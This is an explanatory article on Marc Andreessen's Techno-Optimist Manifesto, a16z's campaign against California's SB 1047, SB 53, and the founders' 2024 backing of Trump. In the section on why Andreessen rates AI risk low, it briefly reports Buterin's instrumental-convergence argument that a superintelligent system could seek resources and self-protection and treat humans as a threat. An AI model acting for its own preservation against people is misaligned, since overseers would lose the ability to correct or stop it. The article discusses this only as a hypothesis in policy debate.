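# Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and its influence on US AI policy and politics

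## What the manifesto argues and what it asks of government

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay of about 5,200 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. He calls for faster technological development under free markets and names the ideas he thinks stand in the way, including "existential risk" and "trust and safety". Over the following three years, his firm campaigned against AI legislation and its founders became large political donors, while US federal policy moved away from the kind of safety rules Andreessen opposes. It is debatable how much the essay's outlook contributed to these developments and how much business interests and party politics would have produced anyway.

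Andreessen became known for Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and then for Netscape, which turned the browser into a commercial product. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies and earns its return if a few of them grow very large. Its AI investments include the chatbot company Character.AI, the French model developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. Faster AI development and lighter rules would benefit these investments whatever the firm's owners believed, so it is hard to separate conviction from financial interest in their statements about AI.

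### The setting in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months legislators were hearing arguments about AI's dangers that had previously been confined to a small circle of researchers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen responded in June with *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the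 world'*).

The manifesto that followed in October drew on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that anonymous Twitter accounts began spreading in 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Supporters of e/acc hold that technology companies already do good on a vast scale by selling useful products, and that AI should come as fast as possible. Andreessen lists two of the movement's leaders, known as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, among his "patron saints" of techno-optimism, alongside Adam Smith, Friedrich Nietzsche and John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel.

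Two weeks after the manifesto, on 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to notify the government of training runs and share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had then used that much computing. Biden also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for such tests, and told other agencies to address AI-aided biological weapons, the labelling of synthetic content, discrimination and the government's own use of AI. The order did not require a licence to build a model or give any official the power to stop one. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

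### From growth to "a form of murder"

Andreessen argues that a society that stops growing falls into zero-sum quarrels and then decay, and that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He says developed countries are losing population and resource use faces both real and political limits, so only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. Most economists would at least partly agree, since standard growth theory also attributes long-run gains in income per head to productivity. But he goes much further, claiming that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates. He cites past successes (the Green Revolution against starvation, vaccines against pandemics, electric light against darkness), but these tell us little about whether technology will solve the next problem, or solve it in time.

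Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Andreessen argues that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers, so prices can coordinate them but a central planner cannot. He answers the suspicion that only the owners of technology gain from it by citing the economist William Nordhaus's figure that creators of a technology capture about 2% of the economic value it produces, while the other 98% goes to society. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

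Nordhaus's 2004 study did put innovators' share of the gains from innovation at 2.2% for American business after 1948, but the figure does not fully support Andreessen's argument. It is an average over past inventions, and it leaves out the harm they caused. A company that keeps 2% of the good it does may also pay for only a small part of the harm, which economists usually treat as a reason for liability rules or regulation. So small a private share does not favour leaving everything to markets either. If inventors keep this little, they will probably invent too little, which is the textbook argument for public research money.

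Andreessen argues that technology and markets together form what he calls, borrowing from the philosopher Nick Land, the techno-capital machine. Prices fall, buyers have money left over, their new wants lead to new products, and the cycle repeats. He also expects wages to rise, because technology makes each worker more productive. In his account, intelligence and energy drive the cycle. He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then increase it a thousandfold, and he thinks the human population could easily reach 50 billion.

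Andreessen values AI because he thinks it expands the supply of intelligence. He calls it a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

He then turns to the enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. He argues that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology for six decades under such names as "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also names as enemies central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, credentialed experts and regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out rivals. He is hardest on the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that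 society should hold back a new technology until someone has shown it to be safe. He calls the principle deeply immoral and blames it for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale. His list groups things that have little in common, such as de-growth, whose advocates want a smaller economy, and risk management, which every bank and airline needs to stay in business.

Andreessen nonetheless calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says it has adherents on the left and the right. Meyer (2023), in a column for Fortune, found this implausible, arguing that the course of a society's progress is inherently political. Meyer is more convincing. Rejecting the Precautionary Principle means taking a side on what governments may do, and Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted the day after publication that the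 Senate majority leader listened to Andreessen. The disclaimer makes more sense as a claim to be nonpartisan. Andreessen accepts a welfare system and national defence paid for out of growth, though he rejects a universal basic income, and he holds that abundance leaves people freer to choose their own religion and politics.

### What a delay would cost

Andreessen's charge of murder depends on a calculation he does not do, which can be illustrated with invented figures. If AI would prevent one million deaths a year, a six-month delay would result in 500,000 deaths. If the extra six months of safety work also cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, the delay would save 800,000 lives in expectation, a net gain of 300,000. The delay would break even if it cut the risk by one in 16,000.

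If AI could save more lives, a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more to be justified, but it could still be justified. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a six-month delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.375 percentage points would still offset them, even without counting the people who would never be born after an extinction.

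One reasonable reply is that nobody knows how to measure a change of one in ten thousand in the risk of something that has never happened, and a method that lets tiny probabilities outweigh likely deaths could justify almost any precaution. Another is that delay might not improve safety, and could even increase the danger if careful developers wait while careless ones carry on. These replies make the calculation uncertain, but they do not justify Andreessen's use of the word "murder", which would require the deaths from delay to be plain and the deaths from haste to be negligible. His argument works only if the risk is almost nil or if slowing down cannot reduce it.

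### Why Andreessen puts the risk near zero

The manifesto hardly argues that the risk from AI is small. Andreessen had made that case four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, with several arguments of very uneven quality.

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argues that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the usual answer in his reply to the manifesto, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). Gathering resources and protecting itself would help a superintelligent system achieve almost any goal, and humans are a predictable threat to its safety. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Buterin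 grants that it is a speculative hypothesis and that stories with many steps deserve suspicion, but he points out that it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. Andreessen's comparison with a toaster does not answer this argument, because a system can pursue a goal without being alive or hating humans, as a chess program does when it plays for checkmate.

His complaint that the fear is unscientific is stronger. Andreessen asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. People who worry about AI should have answers, but in 2023 they agreed on few. Still, being unable to measure a risk does not make it zero, and Andreessen offers no test of his own prediction that AI will never develop motives. Developers could get the missing evidence by testing their models for dangerous behaviour and disclosing the results, which is roughly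 what Biden's order later required.

Much of the essay concerns motives. Andreessen borrows an old idea from the economics of regulation, that Prohibition was supported both by Baptists, who sincerely thought alcohol harmful, and by bootleggers, who made money from the ban. He counts salaried AI safety researchers as bootleggers, along with anyone who would profit from a cartel protected by the government. He also calls the movement around AI risk an apocalyptic cult. His warning about cartels deserves attention, and he supports it with the banking reform of 2010, after which, he says, the banks that were "too big to fail" grew larger. His other claims about motives have no bearing on whether the people worried about AI are right. Andreessen partly admits this when he writes that impugning the actors' motives is not enough. As an investor in AI companies, he also has a financial interest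 in the absence of rules.

Andreessen argues that every important technology from electric lighting to the internet set off a moral panic, and that the fear of AI is another one. Buterin agrees that past pessimists were wrong on balance, and that today's probably are too if AI is just another tool, like the telephone or the printing press. But he thinks AI is a new type of mind that is rapidly gaining in intelligence, and that a closer precedent is humans surpassing monkeys. Most of the disagreement between the two men is about which comparison fits, and the history of earlier technologies cannot settle it.

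### Admirers and critics

On technology in general, Buterin is closer to Andreessen than this quarrel suggests. He thinks its benefits are enormous and that even a decade's delay would do immense harm. But he objects that the manifesto does not consider which technologies to pursue. Some, such as vaccines and secure software, mainly help people to defend themselves, while others mainly help attackers, and he argues that the pursuit of profit will not reliably favour the first kind. He cites two environmental successes that Andreessen's "techno-capital machine" did not achieve unaided. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of public concern moved engineers, companies and governments to work on them. Buterin proposes to speed up defensive technology in particular, a programme he calls d/acc. He is also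 wary of plans to save the world that give a small group extreme and secret power, a fear Andreessen would recognise.

Ezra Klein, a columnist at the New York Times, made a similar point about public policy in *The Reactionary Futurism of Marc Andreessen* (2023). He agreed that regulators had been too heavy-handed with nuclear power, but observed that Andreessen dwells on nuclear power and passes over the advances in solar, wind and batteries that public policy delivered. Klein argued that Andreessen omits these advances because they would make heroes of the wrong people. He called the outlook "reactionary futurism" because it combines optimism about the future with a sour view of present society, and he predicted that so much contempt would turn the public against the politics of growth.

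The statistician Nate Silver went through the manifesto sentence by sentence in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. He counted about 108 statements and agreed with 84% of them. He thought the rest were exaggerated, and he objected to accelerationism where it bears on existential risk from AI. His tally shows how narrow the dispute can be. A reader can accept nearly everything Andreessen believes about growth, markets and energy and still want safety rules for the most powerful AI models, because the case against such rules rests on a few sentences.

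Others objected to the tone. The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing in the Economist, counted 113 uses of "We believe" and called the text a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress", turning Andreessen's charge of cultishness back on him. One passage adapts the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's 1909 *Manifesto of Futurism*, replacing "poetry" with "technology". Marinetti, who later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, is also on the list of patron saints. The borrowing shows a taste for struggle and conquest, but it is weak evidence of a political programme.

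The manifesto appealed to many readers. Tobias Lütke, a founder of Shopify, and Brian Armstrong, a founder of Coinbase, praised it. The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed it with a few reservations, and in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* he welcomed it as the kind of enthusiasm that might shake people out of the gloom of the 2010s. Yuval Levin (2024) approved more coolly in *For Whom Shall We Build?*, valuing the manifesto as a rejection of despair and passivity and judging it mostly resistant to utopian temptations. Smith and Levin were both responding to its confidence, which one can share without thinking the risk from AI is negligible. a16z has continued to promote the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast episode from October 2023, under the label "Perennial".

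### What Andreessen asked of government

The manifesto offers almost no guidance on AI legislation. Andreessen names no bill and proposes no rule, and the closest he comes to a policy is a call to build nuclear power plants. He had set out a programme in his June essay, where he conceded that two of the dangers are real.

The first is misuse. AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, he writes, "no question". He proposes countering this with existing law, since hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and with AI itself, used for cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists. He also recommends cryptographic signatures that let people verify real videos, as a defence against fake ones. These proposals are close to Buterin's d/acc. They are also risk management in the ordinary sense, although four months later Andreessen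 listed "risk management" among the names for the demoralization campaign.

Andreessen rejects limits on AI development as a remedy. He argues that AI is only math and code, which anyone can learn from free courses, so stopping its spread would require a world government watching every computer. The argument is strong for models that developers have already released for download, because nobody can recall the copies. It is much weaker for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Training one takes a data centre full of specialised chips and a great deal of money, and a government can find the few companies that have both without watching every computer.

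The second danger is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not, which Andreessen calls the single greatest risk of AI. He proposes driving AI into the American economy as fast as possible, on the model of Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union. The race with China also gives him his best reply to the calculation that delay could save lives. If an American pause hands the lead to a government he trusts far less, it may save nobody. This reply also assumes that China would not slow down in turn and that safety measures would lose the United States much of its lead, but he does not argue for either assumption.

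The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises the resulting plan, under which large companies and startups should build AI aggressively and without government interference. Open-source AI, which anyone may download and alter, should spread without barriers, and large companies must not win a protected cartel based on "incorrect claims of AI risk". The plan also calls for government and business to work together on the remaining risks, and for Western AI to dominate the world.

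Andreessen gives the state a large role, as a partner in defence and a rival to Beijing, but he leaves no room for a duty on developers that applies before anyone has been harmed. Executive Order 14110 created a mild form of that duty. The manifesto's argument that slowing AI is a form of murder is weak against the order, since sending test results to the Commerce Department might delay a model by a few weeks, if at all. The complaint about cartels fits better because paperwork burdens a small company more than it burdens Google, although few small companies could have afforded a training run above the order's threshold. When a16z set out its politics in 2024, in its Little Tech Agenda, it put startups first.

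## The Little Tech agenda and the campaign against California's SB 1047

### From techno-optimism to Little Tech

On 14 December, two months after the manifesto, Andreessen's partner turned its outlook into a rule for political spending. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced that a16z would support political candidates for the first time, backing anyone who favoured "an optimistic technology-enabled future", whatever their party, and opposing anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He was more specific about AI than the manifesto, writing that it should have to stay within society's laws "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are floating-point operations, the measure of computing that Biden's order, then six weeks old, used for its reporting threshold. That standard ruled out any law that singled out models by their size, even if it imposed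 only light duties.

The firm published a fuller programme on 5 July 2024, during its campaign against SB 1047. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups. Much of the essay repeats the manifesto on growth, nuclear power and regulatory capture. Both texts give "We don't care, because we don't have to" as the motto of monopolies.

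The Agenda, however, drops the manifesto's moral language. It contains no charge of murder or list of enemies, and it does not try to show that AI is safe. AI regulation is one grievance among several, alongside the treatment of cryptocurrency companies, obstacles to selling startups to larger firms, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. The Agenda also calls for government action, including defence contracts for new companies, more skilled immigration and help in foreign markets. This made the case easier to present to legislators, since a politician with no view on the future of civilisation may still want to support small companies.

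Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, thought the new name changed nothing. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) argued that a16z simply spends money to promote its investments. His best evidence is a16z's complaint about acquisitions. Someone worried mainly about the power of Google and Meta would hardly want to make it easier for them to buy young competitors, but a venture capital firm earns its return when they do.

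Karpf shows that the Agenda suits the firm's portfolio, but that doesn't make its claims false. The firm's main economic argument is that rules cost small companies proportionately more, because a large company already employs lawyers and a startup has to hire them. A rule that costs every developer $1 million a year would take a tenth of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million, but a negligible share of Google's. This argument counts against a particular bill only if the bill applies to small companies, and the two sides disagreed about whether SB 1047 did.

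### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill the following February. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

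Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous capabilities. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted version of the protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill barred release if this risk was unreasonable. It also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and let employees take concerns to the authorities. It did not require an official to approve models in advance.

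Under SB 1047, a firm that spent $5 million training its own model would have been far below the threshold and had no duties as a developer. A firm that spent $2 million fine-tuning a large open model released by another company would also have had none, even if the original was a covered model, because it spent less than $10 million. A firm that spent $150 million on computing for a single model and used more than 10^26 operations would have had all the duties above. If $60 million of that had gone to salaries and data instead, the bill would not have applied to the firm, because only spending on computing counted.

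For the third firm, a first violation could bring a civil penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, or $15 million, and a later one up to 30%, or $45 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a firm skipped an audit without causing any such harm or threat, the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance but could not collect these penalties. A $15 million penalty is small beside the $500 million of damage the bill used to define a catastrophe. The state could also sue for damages, including punitive damages, which was a larger threat to a careless developer.

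### The argument between a16z and Wiener

Both sides set out their cases before Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. On 1 July, Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains very young startups (Wiener, 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups behind the bill, lists the changes Wiener made.

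Ramaswamy's claim that the bill would hit startups was mostly weak. He wrote that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million, citing as evidence that several had raised more than that from investors. But a company spends what it raises on staff, offices and several generations of models, while the bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train one model. He also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and that the number of such models would soon triple. That threshold applied to fine-tuning, but the three models he named (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4) had used that much computing in their original training, where the limit was 10^26.

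He also warned that progress in chips would bring ordinary startups under the law, just as a modern phone exceeds the limits that the United States once put on supercomputer exports. The dollar test largely answers this, because a training run that comes to cost less than $100 million falls outside the law, however many operations it uses. The firm's objection about fine-tuning was valid. The July version set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so Wiener was too quick to say that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. The August amendments fixed this with a $10 million minimum that no agency could lower.

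SB 1047 originally required developers to certify the risks of their models under penalty of perjury, and Y Combinator told founders that they could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this categorically false, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, not making an honest mistake. He was right about the law, but an executive would still have had to swear to a forecast. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* said that perjury suits statements about the past much better. Ramaswamy added that frightened lawyers would list every conceivable risk in each certificate, which would make it useless to regulators. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August.

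Wiener was the one who overstated his case on civil liability. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its precautions "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But according to Calvin, the August changes limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, so the July bill must have allowed penalties without either. Wiener also argued that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer. Ramaswamy replied that contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims over purely financial losses. This fairly describes business customers, but not people injured in an AI-assisted attack, who have signed no contract.

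The August amendments met several of a16z's other complaints about liability. Wiener replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, which Ramaswamy had called undefined, with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. He also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator whose discretion the firm feared. The bill kept the annual audit, so the objection that auditors had no agreed standards for judging AI safety still applied. The state was supposed to write rules for auditors by January 2027, a year after the first audits were due.

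Open models were the hardest case. Ramaswamy said the shutdown rule would apply even to models the developer no longer controlled, which would have made open release impossible. Wiener denied this, and the final text required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But the developer would still have had to consider what others might do by modifying a downloaded copy. A cautious company might therefore have decided not to release a model. That could have hurt a firm with $2 million to spend on fine-tuning, even though the bill placed no duties on that firm.

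The bill's defenders could accept all this and reply that nobody should irrevocably release a model able to help build a biological weapon. The final text also protected developers whose model made no material difference to an attack or only repeated information that ordinary people could find elsewhere. The remaining disagreement was about how likely such dangerous models were, and no amendment could have settled it.

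The constitutional objection also still applied to the final bill. Ramaswamy argued that SB 1047 would burden interstate commerce and that nothing in it limited its reach to companies with some connection to California. Wiener said it applied only to developers doing business there, but the final text contains no such condition. This omission was probably less serious than the letter suggests. Courts presume that a state law applies only within the state, as Ramaswamy pointed out, so a judge could have read the condition into the bill. In the 2023 case he cited, the Supreme Court let California keep a pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states.

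Ramaswamy also objected to the bill on principle. He wrote that technology law normally applies when a company sells a product to the public, and almost never regulates development itself. Like Andreessen in June 2023, he relied on existing criminal law to deal with misuse, and he called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil". This argument misses the purpose of the bill, because criminal law punishes the attacker but does not require a developer to find out whether its model would help him. Wiener complained in July that neither firm had suggested another way to reduce the risk. A month later Ramaswamy offered to work constructively with him, but proposed no alternative text.

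The manifesto's outlook shows most clearly here. If catastrophic risk is close to zero, any requirement to prepare for it is wasteful, even one that exempts startups. But a16z also had a financial interest in opposing the bill. It had invested in xAI and Mistral, which might well expect to train models above the threshold, and many of its smaller companies depended on open models.

### The campaign

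By the time a16z began its public campaign, the state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, a podcast the firm released on 6 June, Midha and Harris (2024) told technology companies that the bill had escaped attention and that the Assembly would vote in August. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, reported approvingly that the firm had put up a website against it and that Y Combinator had organised a letter signed by more than 140 startups. By late August, a16z, Y Combinator and OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Fortune (2024). One of a16z's lobbyists was Jason Kinney, a confidant of Governor Gavin Newsom (Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*).

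Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September, its most in any quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). CalMatters (2024) put the total from all organisations at nearly $168 million, a record for the state. But Google was also fighting a bill that would have made platforms pay news outlets, and LAist noted that its filing covers more than 30 bills without dividing the money among them. Such filings cannot show how much a company spent against SB 1047 alone.

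Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote to California lawmakers with objections, and members of Congress from Newsom's party also objected. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she rarely commented on state legislation but felt obliged to in this case (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight days later, she and seven other Californians in the House wrote to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also came out against the bill.

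The supporters were just as mixed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, former OpenAI employees, and Elon Musk. Anthropic moved towards support after Wiener adopted several of its suggestions. A poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account draws on anonymous supporters of the bill. Both houses passed the final version by large majorities at the end of August.

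### The veto and a16z's part in it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also argued that the bill might curtail innovation. His first reason was almost the reverse of a16z's complaint that the bill would reach too many small developers. Astral Codex Ten thought Newsom's explanation insincere, because nobody on either side had asked for stricter rules on small models. One of its sources read Newsom more generously as preferring to regulate the uses of AI, which would be closer to Horowitz's position of December 2023.

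Writers who wanted the bill to pass disagree about how much a16z mattered. Transformer says the firm led the campaign against it. Astral Codex Ten calls a16z's efforts dishonest and the most public and confrontational, but counts the firm as one of several major players and perhaps not the most influential. It gives more weight to Ron Conway, an investor and old ally of Newsom who helped him survive a 2021 recall election and reportedly lobbied against the bill.

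The firm may also have had indirect influence. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist whose startup a16z had backed, published an article against the bill, and both Pelosi and the members of Congress cited her. She may have opposed the bill anyway, as many researchers with no such tie did.

The August amendments are also a poor measure of a16z's power, although they match many of the firm's complaints. Several came from Anthropic, and Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and with Newsom, at a time when California had a large budget deficit. The firm still opposed the amended bill. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) described its effort as "a winning crusade", but Newsom's decision to side with a16z is poor evidence that the firm persuaded him.

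Newsom could probably have vetoed the bill without a16z's involvement. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Pelosi and one of his closest donors also opposed it, and any of them was harder for a Democratic governor to ignore than a venture capital firm. a16z seems to have added an early and very public argument that the bill threatened small companies. This gave opponents a more sympathetic victim than Google, even though the final text exempted nearly all small companies.

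Opposition to SB 1047 depended even less on the manifesto's outlook than on Andreessen Horowitz. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies still opposed the bill. People could evidently take the danger seriously and still dislike the bill, for reasons ranging from cost to a preference for federal law. The companies' opposition also counts against the theory that the bill was a scheme by large developers to shut out small ones. It does not quite refute that theory, since a company may resist a rule that hurts it even if the rule hurts its rivals more. But the bill spared small developers altogether, which would have been an odd way to shut them out.

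### SB 53

In 2025 Senator Scott Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, based on recommendations from a group of experts Newsom had convened after the veto. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Wiener's office in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. It omits SB 1047's compulsory audits, shutdown capability and ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill.

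a16z continued to work against state regulation that year, partly through a group it backed called the American Innovators Network. Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, from an organisation that campaigns against the large technology companies, counted more than 90 of the network's digital advertisements aimed at California over three months, at a cost of at least $50,000, and $40,000 of lobbying in the first half of the year. Those sums are small, and they cover the network's work in the state as a whole, so they are weak evidence of how hard the firm fought SB 53 in particular. Its larger effort was going elsewhere. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, had already argued on a podcast, POLITICO's *How should states regulate AI?*, that the federal government should preempt, or override, state laws on AI development. A federal law of that kind could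 sweep away SB 53 without anyone having to win another vote in Sacramento.

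## Backing Trump in 2024, advising the transition, and funding candidates in 2026

### Why the founders endorsed Trump

On 16 July 2024, while a16z was fighting SB 1047 in California, its founders endorsed Donald Trump for president in *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of their podcast (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). They had published the Little Tech Agenda eleven days earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024) reported that Horowitz called Trump "actually the right choice" for Little Tech and apologised to his mother. Andreessen had supported Democrats for president from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, except in 2012, when he backed Mitt Romney.

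The policy case for Trump covered taxes, AI and crypto. Andreessen put most weight on Biden's plan to tax unrealised capital gains, which he called "the final straw", according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). The Treasury had proposed a minimum tax of 25% on the income of people worth more than $100 million, including gains on assets they had not sold. A founder whose private shares gained $400 million on paper could have owed $100 million without selling any. But people whose wealth was mostly in hard-to-sell assets could have deferred the tax on those assets in return for a later charge. Biden had been proposing versions of the tax since 2022, and Congress had not passed one even when Democrats controlled both houses.

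The two men had a more immediate grievance over crypto. They described themselves as the largest blockchain investors in the world, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued Coinbase, one of their early investments. They said they had asked the commission's chair, Gary Gensler, for a meeting at least half a dozen times and never got one. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) reproduces passages of the podcast in which they said they had also tried and failed to meet Biden. But they had met his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

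Their argument on AI was the closest to the manifesto. Horowitz compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour. Biden's executive order of October 2023 did not outlaw any AI, but it required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Horowitz preferred what Trump had told them over dinner, that AI was "very scary" but that America had to beat China to it. Andreessen had also held in June 2023 that America had to beat China, though he did not find AI scary.

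The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and the founders said they had confirmed this with Trump during their three-hour dinner at his New Jersey golf club. Techdirt described them as delighted that he had rewritten part of his platform after talking to them. They may have influenced the wording, but Trump had already promised at a December 2023 rally to cancel the order.

The tax would have fallen on the founders personally, and the crypto cases threatened companies they owned. The AI order had cost their companies almost nothing. The order was the reason most closely tied to techno-optimism, but the founders had the least money at stake in it, at least in the short run. Andreessen did not call it decisive at the time.

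His disaffection also predated these policies. In a Hoover Institution interview in January 2025, he traced it to 2013, when young social media employees began pressing their companies to act on hate speech and misinformation. He still supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, but by 2018 or 2019 he was "starting to really wonder what was going on". This helps explain why the manifesto lists "trust and safety", the industry's term for such moderation, among its enemies.

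*Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz planned to give significant sums to the campaign. Public records show that Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million in the same election, so Andreessen's money was useful to Trump but hardly essential.

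Horowitz, who had said in July 2024 that the future of America was "literally at stake," ended up helping to fund both presidential campaigns. In October he told his staff that he and his wife would make a significant donation to groups supporting Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. He cited their long friendship with her and did not take back his criticism of Biden's technology policy.

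### What Biden's officials said about AI startups

After the election, Andreessen gave AI a much larger part in the story. He said that in May 2024 he and Horowitz had met "very senior people in the White House", who told them that AI would belong to two or three large companies under direct government control. In an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, quoted at length in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, he said he was told, "There will be no start-ups." When he objected that nobody could ban open-source AI because it was only math and code, an official supposedly answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics in the Cold War and could do so again.

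He told Joe Rogan much the same. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, he said the officials advised against even starting AI companies because "there's no way that we're going to permit that to happen". When Rogan asked what one does after a meeting like that, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!"

Horowitz had described the White House's thinking much more mildly in the July podcast, two months after the trip. He complained, as quoted by Techdirt, that officials there were sure startups would not matter and that "only a few companies" could field big models. That was a fairly ordinary forecast in 2024, when the cost of training frontier models was rising fast. Andreessen later described it as a decision to forbid competition. The podcast was a 90-minute explanation of why startups needed Trump, so it would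 be strange for the founders to leave out a threat to abolish AI startups.

In the Douthat interview, Andreessen did not name the officials. The founders had said they met Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo, but had not said who was at the May meeting or who made the remarks. Nobody from the Biden White House appears to have confirmed the account.

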